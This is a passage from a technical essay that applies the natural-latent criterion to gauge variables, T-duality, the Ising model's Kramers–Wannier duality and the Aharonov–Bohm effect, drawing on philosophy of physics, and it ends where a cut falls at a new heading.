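- If the two observables use separate and unrelated references, r₁ and r₂, their readings r₁s₁ and r₂s₁ are unrelated too. Both readings are gauge-invariant, but neither observable reveals the other's reading. The natural latent is again only the 1-bit product s₁s₂.
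- If r₁ and r₂ agree 99 per cent of the time, each observable leaves 0.08 bits of the other's reading unknown. No exact natural latent exists, but s₁s₂ and r₁s₁ together form an approximate one.

*Why Gauge?* (Rovelli, 2013) gives an example from nuclear physics. In Yang and Mills's 1954 theory, particles come in two kinds, p and n, but nothing intrinsic marks a particle as one or the other. Physicists can call the first particle p and then classify others by comparing them with it, using the field to carry the comparison along a path through space. A detector for p particles must therefore contain its own standard particle. If two laboratories have never compared their standards, one laboratory's "p" need not match the other's.

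Researchers in quantum information treat such a standard as a resource. *Quantum communication, reference frames and gauge theory* explains that parties without a common reference frame are effectively subject to a superselection rule, which restricts the quantum states and measurements available to them. They can lift the restriction by setting up a shared frame, and the degree to which they share one can be quantified. A review, *Reference frames, superselection rules, and quantum information*, distinguishes parties that lack a frame from those whose private frames are uncorrelated. In the two-sign example, this is the difference between having no r and having two unrelated ones.

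If Alice and Bob only agree to write s₁ as +1, they fix the gauge but learn nothing. Comparing s₁ with the same physical object gives them a shared frame and adds an observable. The orbit inequality still applies, but the orbits now include the reference object.

### Gauge noise in stochastic natural latents

Everything so far uses the deterministic redundancy condition. Under the older, stochastic definition, the verdict on the pair (s₁, s₂) is the opposite.

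A stochastic natural latent must also mediate, but the observables don't have to determine it. For two observables, the stochastic redundancy condition requires only that once either is known, the other gives no further information about the latent:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell require that, when there are more than two observables, removing any one of them loses no information about the latent.

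The pair (s₁, s₂) meets this condition. After seeing X₁, Alice knows the product but not which of two sign combinations produced it. Seeing X₂ gives her the same product and no further information about the signs. Since the pair also mediates, it is a stochastic natural latent, even though one of its 2 bits is pure gauge.

Likewise, the whole configuration A is a stochastic natural latent whenever the orbit O is a natural latent and the observables depend on A only through O. A mediates because it determines O and its position on the orbit has no effect on the observables. It meets the redundancy condition because X₁ determines O and X₂ contains no information about the position. A latent that includes a full set of potentials, in any gauge or mixture of gauges, therefore passes this test.

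A gauge variable therefore plays the same part as the private coin tosses that Alice and Bob could add to the block label. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that two such latents contain the same information about the observables. If Alice's latent is the product together with her value of s₁, and Bob's is the product together with his, the theorem guarantees that the products match, but not that the values of s₁ do. Bob can imitate Alice's latent by tossing a coin for the missing sign. His imitation will have the right statistics, but its sign will match hers only half the time.

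The 2025 paper also gives a way to remove the noise. It replaces the latent with a new variable, Alice's probability distribution over the latent given X₁. If X₁ is +1, her distribution gives half the probability to (+1, +1) and half to (−1, −1). If X₁ is −1, the probability is split between the other two combinations. There are only two distributions, one for each orbit, and conditioning on X₂ gives the same one as conditioning on X₁. In this example, the procedure turns a gauge-variant latent into the orbit.

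Extending the conversion to approximate latents is much harder. In the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they expected to largely abandon the stochastic definition, and the September 2025 version of their paper uses the deterministic one. For gauge theories, the choice of definition determines whether the condition excludes gauge-variant content or leaves it unconstrained.

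### Is whatever fails superfluous?

Many philosophers would reach the same verdict about s₁ from the argument, which Ismael gives, that a symmetry between indistinguishable solutions is a sign of superfluous structure. Physicists have used this argument successfully in theories of space and time. Newton's theory, for example, gives each object an absolute velocity, but adding the same constant velocity to everything has no observable effect, so physicists replaced Newton's absolute space with a spacetime that has no absolute velocities.

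The orbit inequality needs only the part of this argument that shows the observables don't distinguish the members of an orbit, so it would hold even if the laws had no symmetry. O can be any variable through which the observables depend on A. If the observables record only the local fields around the Aharonov–Bohm coil, the inequality excludes the phase factor just as it excludes s₁, even though the phase factor is gauge-invariant. If the observables also include interference between electrons, the phase factor can pass the redundancy condition.

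Failing the redundancy condition is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is superfluous. Ismael's warning about the coil also applies here: we have to consider all the phenomena, including those that appear only when one theory is combined with another. The velocity of a molecule in a gas also fails the condition, yet nobody thinks it is fictional. Unlike that velocity, a gauge-variant quantity remains undetermined no matter how many gauge-invariant observables an agent adds.

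The difference between physical and gauge symmetries matters for proposals that connect abstraction with symmetry in general. A forum post, *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, suggests that the concept of a flower should stay the same when we move the flower, view it from another angle or replace its molecules. These operations change the state of the world. *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics* (Giulini, 2026) distinguishes such symmetries from gauge symmetries, which change only the mathematical representative of a physical state. A latent shared by many photographs of a flower leaves out the viewing angle, but the angle is a physical fact, and each photograph may reveal the angle it was taken from.

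Even where the missing quantity is a matter of gauge, philosophers disagree about when we may treat symmetry-related models as equivalent. Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, contrasts two positions. Interpretationalists hold that we may do so as soon as we find that no observation distinguishes the models. Motivationalists hold that the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a better theory, and that we need a coherent account of what the models have in common before we treat them as equivalent. Ehrenfels defends a moderate form of the second view.

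The history of absolute velocity supports the motivationalists' caution. Leibniz proposed that only the relative distances between bodies were real. Although these distances are invariant, neither he nor his followers could build a theory from them that matched Newton's predictions, and a satisfactory account took centuries. The redundancy condition can show that two agents need not share a gauge-variant quantity, but it doesn't supply the laws of a theory without that quantity.

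*Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (Chen, 2024) compares two ways to construct such a theory of electromagnetism. "Reduced" models contain only the field strengths, while the "sophisticated" approach keeps a version of the potential but makes gauge-related models isomorphic. A deterministic natural latent resembles a reduced model because it keeps only invariant content. Stochastic natural latents are closer to the sophisticated approach. They may contain gauge-variant parts, but we count two of them as equivalent if they contain the same information about the data.

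Chen reports the philosopher Neil Dewar's argument that the potential can be useful in explanations even if it is redundant. The field strengths form a table F whose entries satisfy F_μν = −F_νμ. A reduced model takes this property as a basic assumption, but in a model with potentials it follows from the definition F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ, since swapping the indices reverses the sign. Natural latents are a criterion for translation, and a variable that fails it may still be worth keeping for its use in explanations.

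### Rovelli's argument about coupling

Rovelli gives a stronger reason to keep gauge variables. He argues that they describe how a system can couple to other systems, and that calling them redundant makes sense only for an isolated system.

His main example is a fleet of N spaceships on a line in otherwise empty space. The ships can measure only the distances between them. Shifting every ship by the same amount, even an amount that varies with time, is a gauge transformation. The N − 1 distances between neighbouring ships are invariant, and they seem to give a complete description of the fleet.

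Then a second fleet of M ships arrives, with its own M − 1 distances. Together the two fleets have N + M − 1 independent distances, one more than the two separate lists contain. The extra one is the gap between the last ship of the first fleet and the first ship of the second. It is the difference between two positions, each gauge-variant in its own fleet, and the distances within the fleets don't determine it.

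In three-dimensional space the shortfall is larger. Giulini considers two groups of at least three particles each, where only the distances between particles are physical. A group of N′ particles has 3N′ − 6 independent quantities and a group of N″ has 3N″ − 6. The combined system has 3(N′ + N″) − 6, which is six more than the two groups have in total. These six give the position and orientation of one group relative to the other. The gravitational energy between the groups depends on them, so writing that energy in terms of variables that each belong to one group requires the gauge-variant positions.

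Similarly, the usual expression for the coupling between an electron and the electromagnetic field multiplies the electron's current by the potential, which is gauge-variant. Giulini notes that the product's total over space and time is still gauge-invariant, because electric charge is conserved.

In the sign example, suppose one system has signs s₁ and s₂, a second has t₁ and t₂, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. While the systems are apart, a gauge transformation can flip both signs of either system without changing the other, and the natural latents are the products s₁s₂ and t₁t₂, with 1 bit each. When the systems meet, the only remaining gauge transformation flips all four signs together, so the product s₂t₁ is also invariant. If two observables each record all three products, the natural latent has 3 bits. The two earlier latents supply 2 of these bits and no information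 about the third.

This doesn't contradict the orbit inequality, because combining the systems adds s₂t₁ to the observables and so changes the orbits. But it shows that an agent can't always build the natural latent of a whole from the natural latents of its parts. If Alice keeps only s₁s₂ and t₁t₂, she has to add a new variable to her model when the systems are combined. Bob, who kept all four signs, can already express the comparison s₂t₁, but he doesn't know its result in advance because he assigned signs to each system by a separate convention.

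Rovelli concludes that observers can measure gauge variables but cannot predict them. The reading depends on a relation between the measured system and the measuring device, which plays the role of the second fleet, so the dynamics of the measured system alone don't determine it. In one of his examples, a non-rotating black hole alone in the universe has no meaningful position or velocity in general relativity, because solutions in which it seems to move are gauge-equivalent to one in which it is at rest. Real black holes have positions and velocities relative to their host galaxies. Alice and Bob can treat such a reading like any other observable. Even if both are entirely uncertain about it beforehand, it will belong to their natural latent if each part of the data records it and they use the same reference.

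Rovelli objects to restricting ourselves to the invariants of an isolated system, which he says makes us "blind to a fine structure of the world". He doesn't claim that it is wrong to work only with invariant quantities. At least in classical physics, we can always enlarge the system to include whatever it couples to, and the gauge variable then becomes part of an invariant relation. Ismael reads him as saying that gauge-variant quantities are implicitly relational, so the mistake is to treat them as absolute. On that reading, the redundancy condition correctly excludes s₂ as a property of the first system alone, and the product s₂t₁ becomes a candidate once the agents' data include both systems.

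## Do dual descriptions have the same natural latent?

Agents who work in different gauges make the same predictions about the same data, but agents who use dual theories may not. A duality can pair different observables, so some duals share a natural latent and others don't. The natural latents below for strings and magnets are deductions from published formulas.

### When the theorem applies to duals

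Suppose Alice uses one dual description and Bob uses the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies if Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to the same observables and divide those observables into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Any natural latents they have are then isomorphic.

An isomorphism between two descriptions shows that their natural latents have the same form, but it doesn't show that they are the same latent. Suppose a pair of envelopes in London holds two cards of the same colour, red or blue with equal odds, and a pair in Tokyo is filled the same way but independently. The two set-ups are isomorphic, since every outcome in London has a counterpart in Tokyo with the same probability, and each has a natural latent of 1 bit. But knowing the colour in London doesn't help anyone guess the colour in Tokyo.

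In *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories*, Butterfield (2018) argues that some dualities in physics are like this. He says that duals that disagree may either contradict each other about a single subject or describe different subjects that have the same structure. He compares the second case to the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. We cannot tell isomorphic copies apart by comparing their form alone, so we also have to know what each theory's terms refer to.

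De Haro and Cinti likewise hold that whether duals make the same predictions depends on how we interpret them. Under an "internal" interpretation, only the structure the duals share has physical meaning, so both describe the same part of the world. Under an "external" interpretation, the structure specific to each dual has physical meaning too. Alice and Bob therefore have the same observables if the interpretation is internal, but if it is external they have to check whether each observable in Alice's data is the same as its counterpart in Bob's.

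The position and momentum representations of a quantum particle pass this check easily. Alice can describe the particle with a wave function of position, and Bob can use its Fourier transform, a function of momentum. De Haro and Cinti explain that this transform preserves the value of every quantity, so Alice and Bob calculate the same probabilities for any experiment. If they also divide the experimental record the same way, they must share any natural latent it has.

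### Strings on a circle

String theory replaces point particles with tiny strings and requires more than three dimensions of space. Physicists suppose that the extra dimensions are curled up, which would explain why nobody notices them. In the simplest case, one extra dimension is a circle of radius R.

Two whole numbers describe how a closed string relates to this circle. The momentum number n describes its motion around the circle, since quantum mechanics allows only momenta that are multiples of 1/R. The winding number w counts how many times the string wraps around the circle. *Introduction to String Theory* (2023) gives the formula for the mass M:

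M² = (n/R)² + (wR/α′)² + terms for the string's vibrations,

where α′ is a constant whose square root is the characteristic length of a string. If we replace R with α′/R and swap n with w, the first two terms trade places and M stays the same. The vibration terms don't change either. This correspondence between large and small circles is called T-duality.

The following table compares circles of radius 2 and 1/2, in units where α′ = 1. The last column gives the sum of the first two terms in the formula.

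| Numbers (n, w) if R = 2 | Numbers (n, w) if R = 1/2 | Contribution to M² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4.25 |

According to *Lectures on String Theory* (2009), the match extends beyond masses to the interactions between strings. Equal masses alone would not satisfy the theorem's premise, because two theories with the same masses could still give different results for string collisions. *TASI Lectures on D-Branes* calls the theories at the two radii "physically identical" and describes T-duality as an exact symmetry of perturbative string theory, in which physicists calculate by adding successive corrections for the interactions.

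Butterfield reports the usual argument that an observer could not tell the duals apart by measuring the circle, for example by timing a photon's trip around it. The argument goes back to a 1989 thought experiment by Robert Brandenberger and Cumrun Vafa. Both duals predict the same travel time, but one describes the trip as passing through ordinary space and the other as passing through an internal "winding space". De Haro and Cinti add that any such measurement would find a large circle, whichever radius the theory assigns to the dimension.

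Suppose two laboratories each measure the masses of many strings, accurately enough to identify the spectrum. Their results, X₁ and X₂, are linked only by the radius. Alice thinks the radius is equally likely to be 2 or 3. Bob uses the dual theory and thinks it is 1/2 or 1/3. The smallest non-zero contribution to M² is 1/4 if Alice's radius is 2 and 1/9 if it is 3. Alice attributes this contribution to momentum and Bob to winding, but they predict the same measurements.

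Alice can determine her radius from either laboratory's results, and once she knows it, one laboratory's results don't help her predict the other's. Her radius is therefore a natural latent, with an entropy of 1 bit. Bob's radius is a natural latent for the same reasons. It always equals 1 divided by hers, so Alice's "2" and Bob's "1/2" label the same event in the data.

The result changes if Alice considers both duals possible. Suppose she thinks the radius is 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. The radius has an entropy of 2 bits, but the data can't distinguish 2 from 1/2 or 3 from 1/3. Each laboratory's results therefore leave 1 bit of the radius unknown, so the radius fails the redundancy condition. The natural latent is the larger of R and 1/R, which is either 2 or 3. The orbit inequality applies here too, with the pair R and 1/R in place of a gauge orbit. *Introduction to String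 Theory* similarly suggests counting only circles larger than the string length as distinct.

All this depends on using strings as probes. A point particle can move around a circle but can't wind around it, so the circle contributes only (n/R)² to its M². For n = 1, 2 and 3, that contribution is 0.25, 1 and 2.25 if the radius is 2, but 4, 16 and 36 if the radius is 1/2. If the data included point particles, Alice and Bob would make different predictions and the theorem would no longer apply.

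### A chain of spins

The Ising model represents a magnet as a lattice of spins, each either +1 (up) or −1 (down), in which neighbouring spins tend to agree. Its only parameter, K, is the strength of this tendency divided by the temperature. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ s s′), where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring spins s and s′. A large K means a low temperature and strong agreement.

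The simplest case is a one-dimensional chain with free ends and no external magnetic field. At K = 3, two neighbouring spins differ with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.0025. For spins ten steps apart, their product averages (tanh 3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.952, so they differ with probability (1 − 0.952)/2 ≈ 0.024. Given one of these two spins, the other therefore still has an entropy of about 0.16 bits.

With the spins numbered along the chain, Alice's X₁ is every spin up to and including s₀, and X₂ is every spin from s₁₀ onward. The sign of s₀ mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, because the two parts of the chain can influence each other only through it. X₁ determines s₀, while X₂ leaves 0.16 bits of uncertainty about it. The sign is therefore an approximate natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. No exact one exists, because every combination of spins has positive probability.

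For each pair of neighbours, Bob instead records a bond variable b, which is +1 if the spins agree and −1 if they don't. The energy of the chain depends only on the bonds, so Bob can calculate its thermodynamic properties without mentioning spins. His calculation is also much easier, because the bonds are independent and each is −1 with probability 0.0025.

If Bob puts the bonds on the left into X₁ and the bonds on the right into X₂, the two parts share no information, so his natural latent is a constant, with zero entropy. Alice's two parts, by contrast, share about 0.84 bits of information.

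The map from spins to bonds is two-to-one because flipping every spin leaves every bond unchanged. Bob's description therefore omits the one fact that Alice's distant spins share. He could make the map reversible by recording s₀ along with the bonds. But if he put s₀ with the data on the left, the bonds on the right would still carry no information about it, and his natural latent would still be constant.

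This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem. If the shared observables are the spins, Bob's bonds alone don't assign probabilities to them, so the theorem's premise fails. If the shared observables are only the bonds, Alice and Bob agree on the distribution and both have a constant natural latent. The overall sign in Alice's model is then like s₁ in the earlier example of two hidden signs. In a real magnet, though, an observer can detect the overall sign with a compass, so flipping every spin is a physical change rather than a change of gauge.

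### Kramers–Wannier duality

In two dimensions, the Ising model has two distinct phases. Below a critical temperature, most of the spins in a large lattice point the same way. Above it, the lattice has no overall direction. In 1941, Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier discovered a duality that pairs each low temperature with a high one. For a square lattice, K and its dual K* satisfy

sinh(2K) · sinh(2K*) = 1.

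They used this relation to locate the critical temperature. If there is only one transition, it must occur where K equals K*, at K ≈ 0.441. Three years later, Lars Onsager found an exact solution to the model and confirmed the value.

A lattice with K = 0.5 is in the ordered phase. The forum post *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* describes its natural latent without using that name. The majority direction in one small region is a good guide to the majority direction in a distant region, and given this shared direction, the two regions are nearly independent. The direction is therefore an approximate natural latent, and its entropy is 1 bit because up and down are equally likely. By the standard formula for the magnetisation, a single spin points the majority way about 95.6 per cent of the time. Observing one spin therefore leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty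 about the direction, and observing a larger region leaves much less.

The dual of K = 0.5 is K* ≈ 0.386, which is in the disordered phase. Correlations there shrink by a factor of e about every 4.4 steps along the lattice. The average product of two spins 50 steps apart is at most about 0.00001. Distant regions are almost independent, so their natural latent is approximately a constant. Kramers–Wannier duality therefore pairs a lattice that has a 1-bit natural latent with one that has only a trivial natural latent.

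#### Matching sums without matching configurations

The duality can pair such different lattices because it matches their partition functions. The partition function Z(K) is the sum of the weights exp(K Σ s s′) over all configurations. Physicists can calculate the energy, heat capacity and other bulk properties from how Z varies with K.

Writing each partition function as a sum over closed loops, ignoring edge effects, shows how the match works. On the low-temperature side, the loops separate regions of up spins from regions of down spins. Each link that a loop crosses multiplies the weight by e^(−2K). The smallest loop surrounds a single reversed spin and crosses four links, so at K = 0.5 its weight is e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 relative to a fully aligned lattice.

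On the high-temperature side, the weight of each link between neighbouring spins t and t′ equals cosh K* · (1 + t t′ tanh K*). If we multiply these weights and sum over all the spins, any term in which a spin appears an odd number of times cancels. In the remaining terms, the links form closed loops, and each link contributes a factor of tanh K*. The smallest loop is a square of four links. Since tanh K* = e^(−2K), its weight is again 0.018, and the weights of longer loops also match.

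Each pattern of loops comes from particular arrangements of spins on the low-temperature side, but on the high-temperature side it is a term that remains after summing over every arrangement. Matching the loops therefore doesn't match any configuration of one lattice with a configuration of the other. Butterfield makes this explicit when he fits the example to the general definition of duality by taking a "state" to be a whole partition function and setting the microscopic configurations aside. But Alice needs probabilities for those configurations to find a natural latent.

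The overall direction also disappears in this procedure, because flipping every spin in a configuration leaves its boundaries the same. Butterfield gives a formula that simplifies to Z(K) = 2 (sinh 2K)ᴺ Z(K*) for N spins, where the initial factor of 2 counts the original and flipped configurations. This factor has no noticeable effect on the properties of a large lattice, but the two configurations are the two values of Alice's natural latent.

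#### Matching averages without matching probabilities

The duality also matches correlations, but indirectly. The average product of two spins in one lattice equals a ratio of partition functions in the other. The numerator is the partition function with the coupling reversed on a line of links, so that neighbours across those links tend to disagree.

Neighbouring spins give the simplest example. By Onsager's solution, the average of s s′ at K = 0.5 is 0.873, which means that neighbours agree 93.6 per cent of the time. In the dual lattice, neighbours agree only 75.9 per cent of the time. The duality relates 0.873 to the average of exp(−2K* t t′), where t and t′ are neighbours in the dual lattice. This quantity is 0.462 when they agree and 2.164 when they disagree, so its average is

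0.759 × 0.462 + 0.241 × 2.164 ≈ 0.873.

The two quantities have equal averages, but one takes the values +1 and −1 with probabilities 0.936 and 0.064, while the other takes 0.462 and 2.164 with probabilities 0.759 and 0.241. No relabelling can turn one into the other, because relabelling doesn't change probabilities. Equal averages therefore don't satisfy the theorem's premise.

De Haro and Cinti describe a dual magnetisation, or "disorder parameter", which is zero in the ordered phase and non-zero in the disordered one. It doesn't provide the missing latent at high temperature. *Entropic Order* (2025) explains that if we try to measure this kind of order with a local variable, the weights in the model stop being real numbers, so we can't interpret them as probabilities. In terms of the original spins, the "order" is the disordered phase's insensitivity to reversing some of the couplings.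 That describes how the lattice would respond to a change, and an observer can't read it from each region as a shared value.

#### Making the flip a gauge transformation

*Introduction to Generalized Symmetries* (2026) states the duality more carefully, relating the ordinary Ising model at K* to a modified model at K in which flipping the spins is a gauge transformation. In the modified model, the majority direction is gauge-variant, so the orbit inequality excludes it from any natural latent. This removes the 1-bit latent from the low-temperature side before the two models are compared.

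Quantum versions of the model show the same loss. *Non-Invertible Duality Transformation Between SPT and SSB Phases* (2023) identifies the Kramers–Wannier transformation with this gauging step and notes that it has no inverse. *Topological Defects on the Lattice* (2020) shows that applying the transformation twice gives the original state plus a copy with every spin flipped. If flipping the spins reverses the sign of the state, the two cancel. An ordinary translation between descriptions, followed by its reverse, would always return the original state.

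### Do duals describe the same world?

Most of the philosophers who discuss the Ising model example say that the two dual descriptions are about different systems. De Haro and Cinti say that the two lattices are not even empirically equivalent on the usual interpretation, because one is hot and the other is cold. Butterfield classifies them as different subjects with the same structure, and points out that one world could contain both lattices. T-duality is more controversial, because each dual is supposed to describe the entire universe.

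Le Bihan and Read (2018), in *Duality and ontology*, survey the options for realists, who want physical theories to tell us what the world is like. Applied to circles of radius 2 and 1/2, the options are:

- Underdetermination: the world may be as either dual describes it, and we can't find out which.
- Discrimination: only one of the duals could be right about the world.
- Common core: the world contains only what the duals have in common.
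- Nihilism: neither dual describes the actual world, perhaps because neither is a final theory.
- Overarching theory: both duals are parts or limits of a deeper theory. Many string theorists hope to find one, which they call M-theory.
- Pluralism: each dual correctly describes a different part of one world.

Dawid (2025), in *Separating Ontology from Realist Commitment*, reports that the common-core view has gained considerable support in recent years, though he proposes a different answer. De Haro and Cinti explain that in T-duality, the common core includes the existence of an extra dimension but not its size. They credit the argument to the philosopher Nick Huggett, who uses it to distinguish physical space from the space in the equations of string theory.

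Le Bihan and Read point out that identifying a common core doesn't by itself solve the realist's problem, because it adds a third candidate world to the original two, and all three fit the evidence. Occam's razor might favor the common core, but they take it as practical advice about which theories to work with, not as proof that the other worlds are impossible. Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles would solve the problem if we take it to mean that two worlds can't differ only in undetectable ways, but they ask why a realist should accept that principle.

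Even a settled historical case can be classified in more than one way. De Haro and Cinti treat modern quantum mechanics as the common core of matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, but Le Bihan and Read treat it as an overarching theory because it allows more solutions than either original theory.

In *Dual Theories*, Rickles (2014) compares duality to gauge freedom. He argues that duals don't compete, because they conflict only over unphysical structure. Each is like a coordinate system that suits some problems better than others. He treats the radius in T-duality as a gauge quantity, which agrees with the earlier calculation in which Alice gave equal odds to four radii. He accepts that point particles would distinguish the two circles, but replies that adding them would produce different theories.

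Butterfield disagrees. He argues that both T-duals are about the same universe and contradict each other about the size of one of its dimensions. He compares them to two versions of Newton's theory that differ on which objects are at absolute rest. No experiment could decide between those versions, but Newton would still have said that they contradicted each other. Butterfield agrees that a duality may be a good reason to look for a better theory, but says this doesn't change what the existing theories mean. He takes the same view of gauge/gravity duality, whose duals differ on the number of dimensions.

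An example of Huggett's, which Butterfield quotes, helps locate the disagreement. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k oscillates at a rate that depends only on k/m. Exchanging the roles of position and momentum gives a dual oscillator with mass 1/k and stiffness 1/m. In suitable units, a mass of 2 on a spring of stiffness 8 is dual to a mass of 1/8 on a spring of stiffness 1/2, and k/m is 4 for both. If Alice's data consist only of two batches of timings, her natural latent is the rate of oscillation, which doesn't distinguish the duals. She can tell them apart if she can also weigh the mass.

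Huggett accepts that the two oscillators are physically different, because we can measure their masses independently. But if a theory describes everything there is, no further measurement could distinguish it from its dual. He concedes that logic doesn't force us to identify such duals, but says that good scientific practice is to treat their differences as unphysical. Butterfield rejects this last step. De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, takes a position between them. He accepts that for some dualities we can't decide between the two theories using evidence, but argues this is benign.

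### Which view do natural latents favour?

Suppose we count two descriptions as the same abstraction when they have isomorphic natural latents for the same data. For T-duality, this criterion is closest to the common-core view. The larger of R and α′/R is a natural latent and is part of the common core, which is what the duals share. The choice between R and α′/R is not part of either. The natural latent contains less than the common core, because it includes only what can be learned from each part of the data, while the common core is a complete theory.

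The criterion also supports Rickles's comparison with gauge freedom for T-duality, but not for dualities in general. His list of dualities includes the pairing of order with disorder, where the natural latents of the two Ising lattices have different entropies. He could reply that he defines duals as theories with matching observables, so the lattices are equivalent only in the quantities that match. That would save the comparison, but the equivalence would then leave out the majority direction, the main thing that distant parts of a cold magnet have in common.

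Le Bihan and Read suggest that if a duality is many-to-one, with several solutions of one theory corresponding to a single solution of its dual, a realist who accepts Leibniz's principle has a reason to prefer the dual. In the Ising chain, this argument would favour Bob's bonds over Alice's spins. It works only if no one can observe the overall sign, which is also when the sign fails the redundancy condition.

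The criterion is also compatible with an overarching theory. If M-theory predicts the same string data and fully explains the correlations in them, its latents must determine the larger of R and α′/R. Pluralism makes no difference to the criterion, because a world with both circles gives the same data as a world with one. Le Bihan and Read raise a related objection. They compare pluralism to saying that every gauge-equivalent potential exists, which would be pointless because any one of them would account for the observations.

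A realist who believes that the radius is 2 can accept all of this without changing her mind, because she need not accept Leibniz's principle or any other premise that would leave no real difference between a radius of 2 and a radius of 1/2. She might also hope that physicists will find a probe that distinguishes the two circles, as point particles would.

A problem with her position is that, as long as strings are the only probes, no observation can change the relative odds she gives to 2 and 1/2, just as no observation could change Alice's prior over gauges. She might prefer 2 because it makes the theory simpler or gives better explanations, but Le Bihan and Read object that she would then have to show that theories with such virtues are more likely to be true.

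## How much depends on the way the observables are divided?

In the string example, Alice and Bob had isomorphic natural latents because both put one laboratory's results into X₁ and the other's into X₂. In the spin chain, Bob divided the bonds while Alice divided the spins. This put different information on each side, and Bob lost the 1-bit latent that Alice found. A natural latent is defined for a particular division of the data, so two agents who agree on every probability can still have different natural latents. The worked examples below apply Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to cases they don't discuss.

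Suppose four cards lie in a row. Cards 1 and 2 always have the same colour, and so do cards 3 and 4. Each pair is red or blue with equal odds, independently of the other pair. The natural latent depends on how we group the cards:

| Cards in X₁ | Cards in X₂ | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | A constant | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | Colour of the first pair | 1 bit |
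| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Colours of both pairs | 2 bits |

If Alice uses the last grouping and Bob uses the first, each has a natural latent for the same four cards, but Alice's has 2 bits and Bob's is a constant. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that both divide the cards the same way.

With gases, too, the shared quantities depend on which chunks we choose. Suppose a piston separates two cylinders of gas. It slides freely but doesn't conduct heat, so the pressures become equal while the temperatures can differ. Two distant chunks of gas from the same cylinder share a temperature and a pressure. If we instead take one chunk from each cylinder, and nothing else links their temperatures, the chunks share only the pressure.

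### Dualities that regroup the data

Alice and Bob could avoid this problem by agreeing on a grouping, and in everyday cases the obvious choice is to group things by location. But the same thing can have different locations in dual theories. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) give the example of a chain of two-level quantum systems, with a coupling of strength J between neighbours and a field of strength h at each site. This quantum relative of the Ising model has a version of Kramers–Wannier duality.

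The dual description uses a new chain with the same number of sites. One basic quantity at each new site compares two neighbouring old sites. Another is the product of a quantity from every old site between the start of the chain and that point. Apart from some terms at the ends, the new chain has the same form as the old one with J and h exchanged. In both descriptions, only neighbouring sites interact.

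Suppose the chain has 100 sites. Alice puts the first 50 old sites into X₁ and the rest into X₂, and Bob does the same with the new sites. Although both cut the chain in the middle, they divide the observables differently. One of the quantities at Bob's site 51 is a product over 51 of Alice's sites, including all 50 in her left half, so a measurement that is local to the right half for Bob is a joint measurement on more than half of the chain for Alice.

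### A flux shared between two arcs

Some quantities in gauge theories are spread out in every description. Suppose a ring of links surrounds a shielded coil and each link has a sign of +1 or −1, as in the earlier lattice example. The product of all the signs is gauge-invariant and represents the magnetic flux through the coil. The flux bit f is 0 if the product is +1 and 1 if it is −1.

Now we cut the ring into two arcs. The parity of an arc is 0 if it contains an even number of −1 links and 1 if the number is odd. A gauge transformation at either end of an arc flips its parity, so a detector can record the parity only relative to charged matter at the two ends. Both arcs have the same ends, so if both detectors use the same matter as their reference, its contribution cancels when we compare their readings. The flux bit is then the XOR of the readings, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if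 they differ.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two readings, with all four combinations equally likely. If X₁ is 0, then X₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the flux bit. In symbols,

H(f|X₁) = H(f|X₂) = 1 bit,  H(f|X₁, X₂) = 0.

The flux bit therefore fails the redundancy condition by as much as a single bit can. It also fails the mediation condition, because the readings are independent at first, but anyone who knows the flux can calculate one from the other. Since independent readings share no information, the natural latent across the arcs is a constant.

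This result also holds when the odds are uneven. If each arc's reading is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of the other, knowing one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flux. One reading now helps predict the flux, but the natural latent is still a constant because the readings are independent.

The flux becomes a natural latent if Alice and Bob use two devices that each go all the way around the ring. Each device records f, so either reading determines it, and once f is known, neither reading says anything further about the other. Cutting the ring differently changes nothing about the flux, but it changes what the two parts of the data have in common:

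| Observables | Bits of flux unknown given one | Bits unknown given both | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arcs, with no charged matter | 1 | 1 | A constant |
| Two arcs, with charged matter at the ends | 1 | 0 | A constant |
| Two devices that circle the ring | 0 | 0 | The flux bit |

In the first row, the arcs contain no gauge-invariant information about the flux, even together. This difference between the first two rows has been central to the philosophical debate about the Aharonov–Bohm effect.

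### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

In units where the electron's charge is 1, the phase factor exp(i∮A·dx) shifts the Aharonov–Bohm interference pattern. The integral is around the closed loop formed by the electron's two paths past the coil. Physicists call this factor the holonomy of the loop. Its counterpart in lattice gauge theory is a Wilson loop, and the product of the signs around the ring is a simple example.

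Gomes (2025), in *The Aharonov-Bohm effect*, explains why the phase belongs to the whole loop. A gauge transformation changes the integral along each path by an amount that depends only on the path's endpoints. These changes cancel around a closed loop, but how much of the phase the electron picked up on each side depends on the choice of gauge.

Suppose the current in the coil is either off or set so that the phase factor is −1, which swaps the bright and dark fringes. If the dark fringes are completely dark, observing where one electron lands leaves, on average, about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the setting. Observing thirty electrons leaves less than 0.00001 bits. The setting is therefore a very good approximate natural latent for two interferometers that each collect thirty electrons. Their loops can have different shapes, because the field is zero outside the coil and any loop that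 goes around it once in the same direction has the same phase.

#### Can the parts fix the whole?

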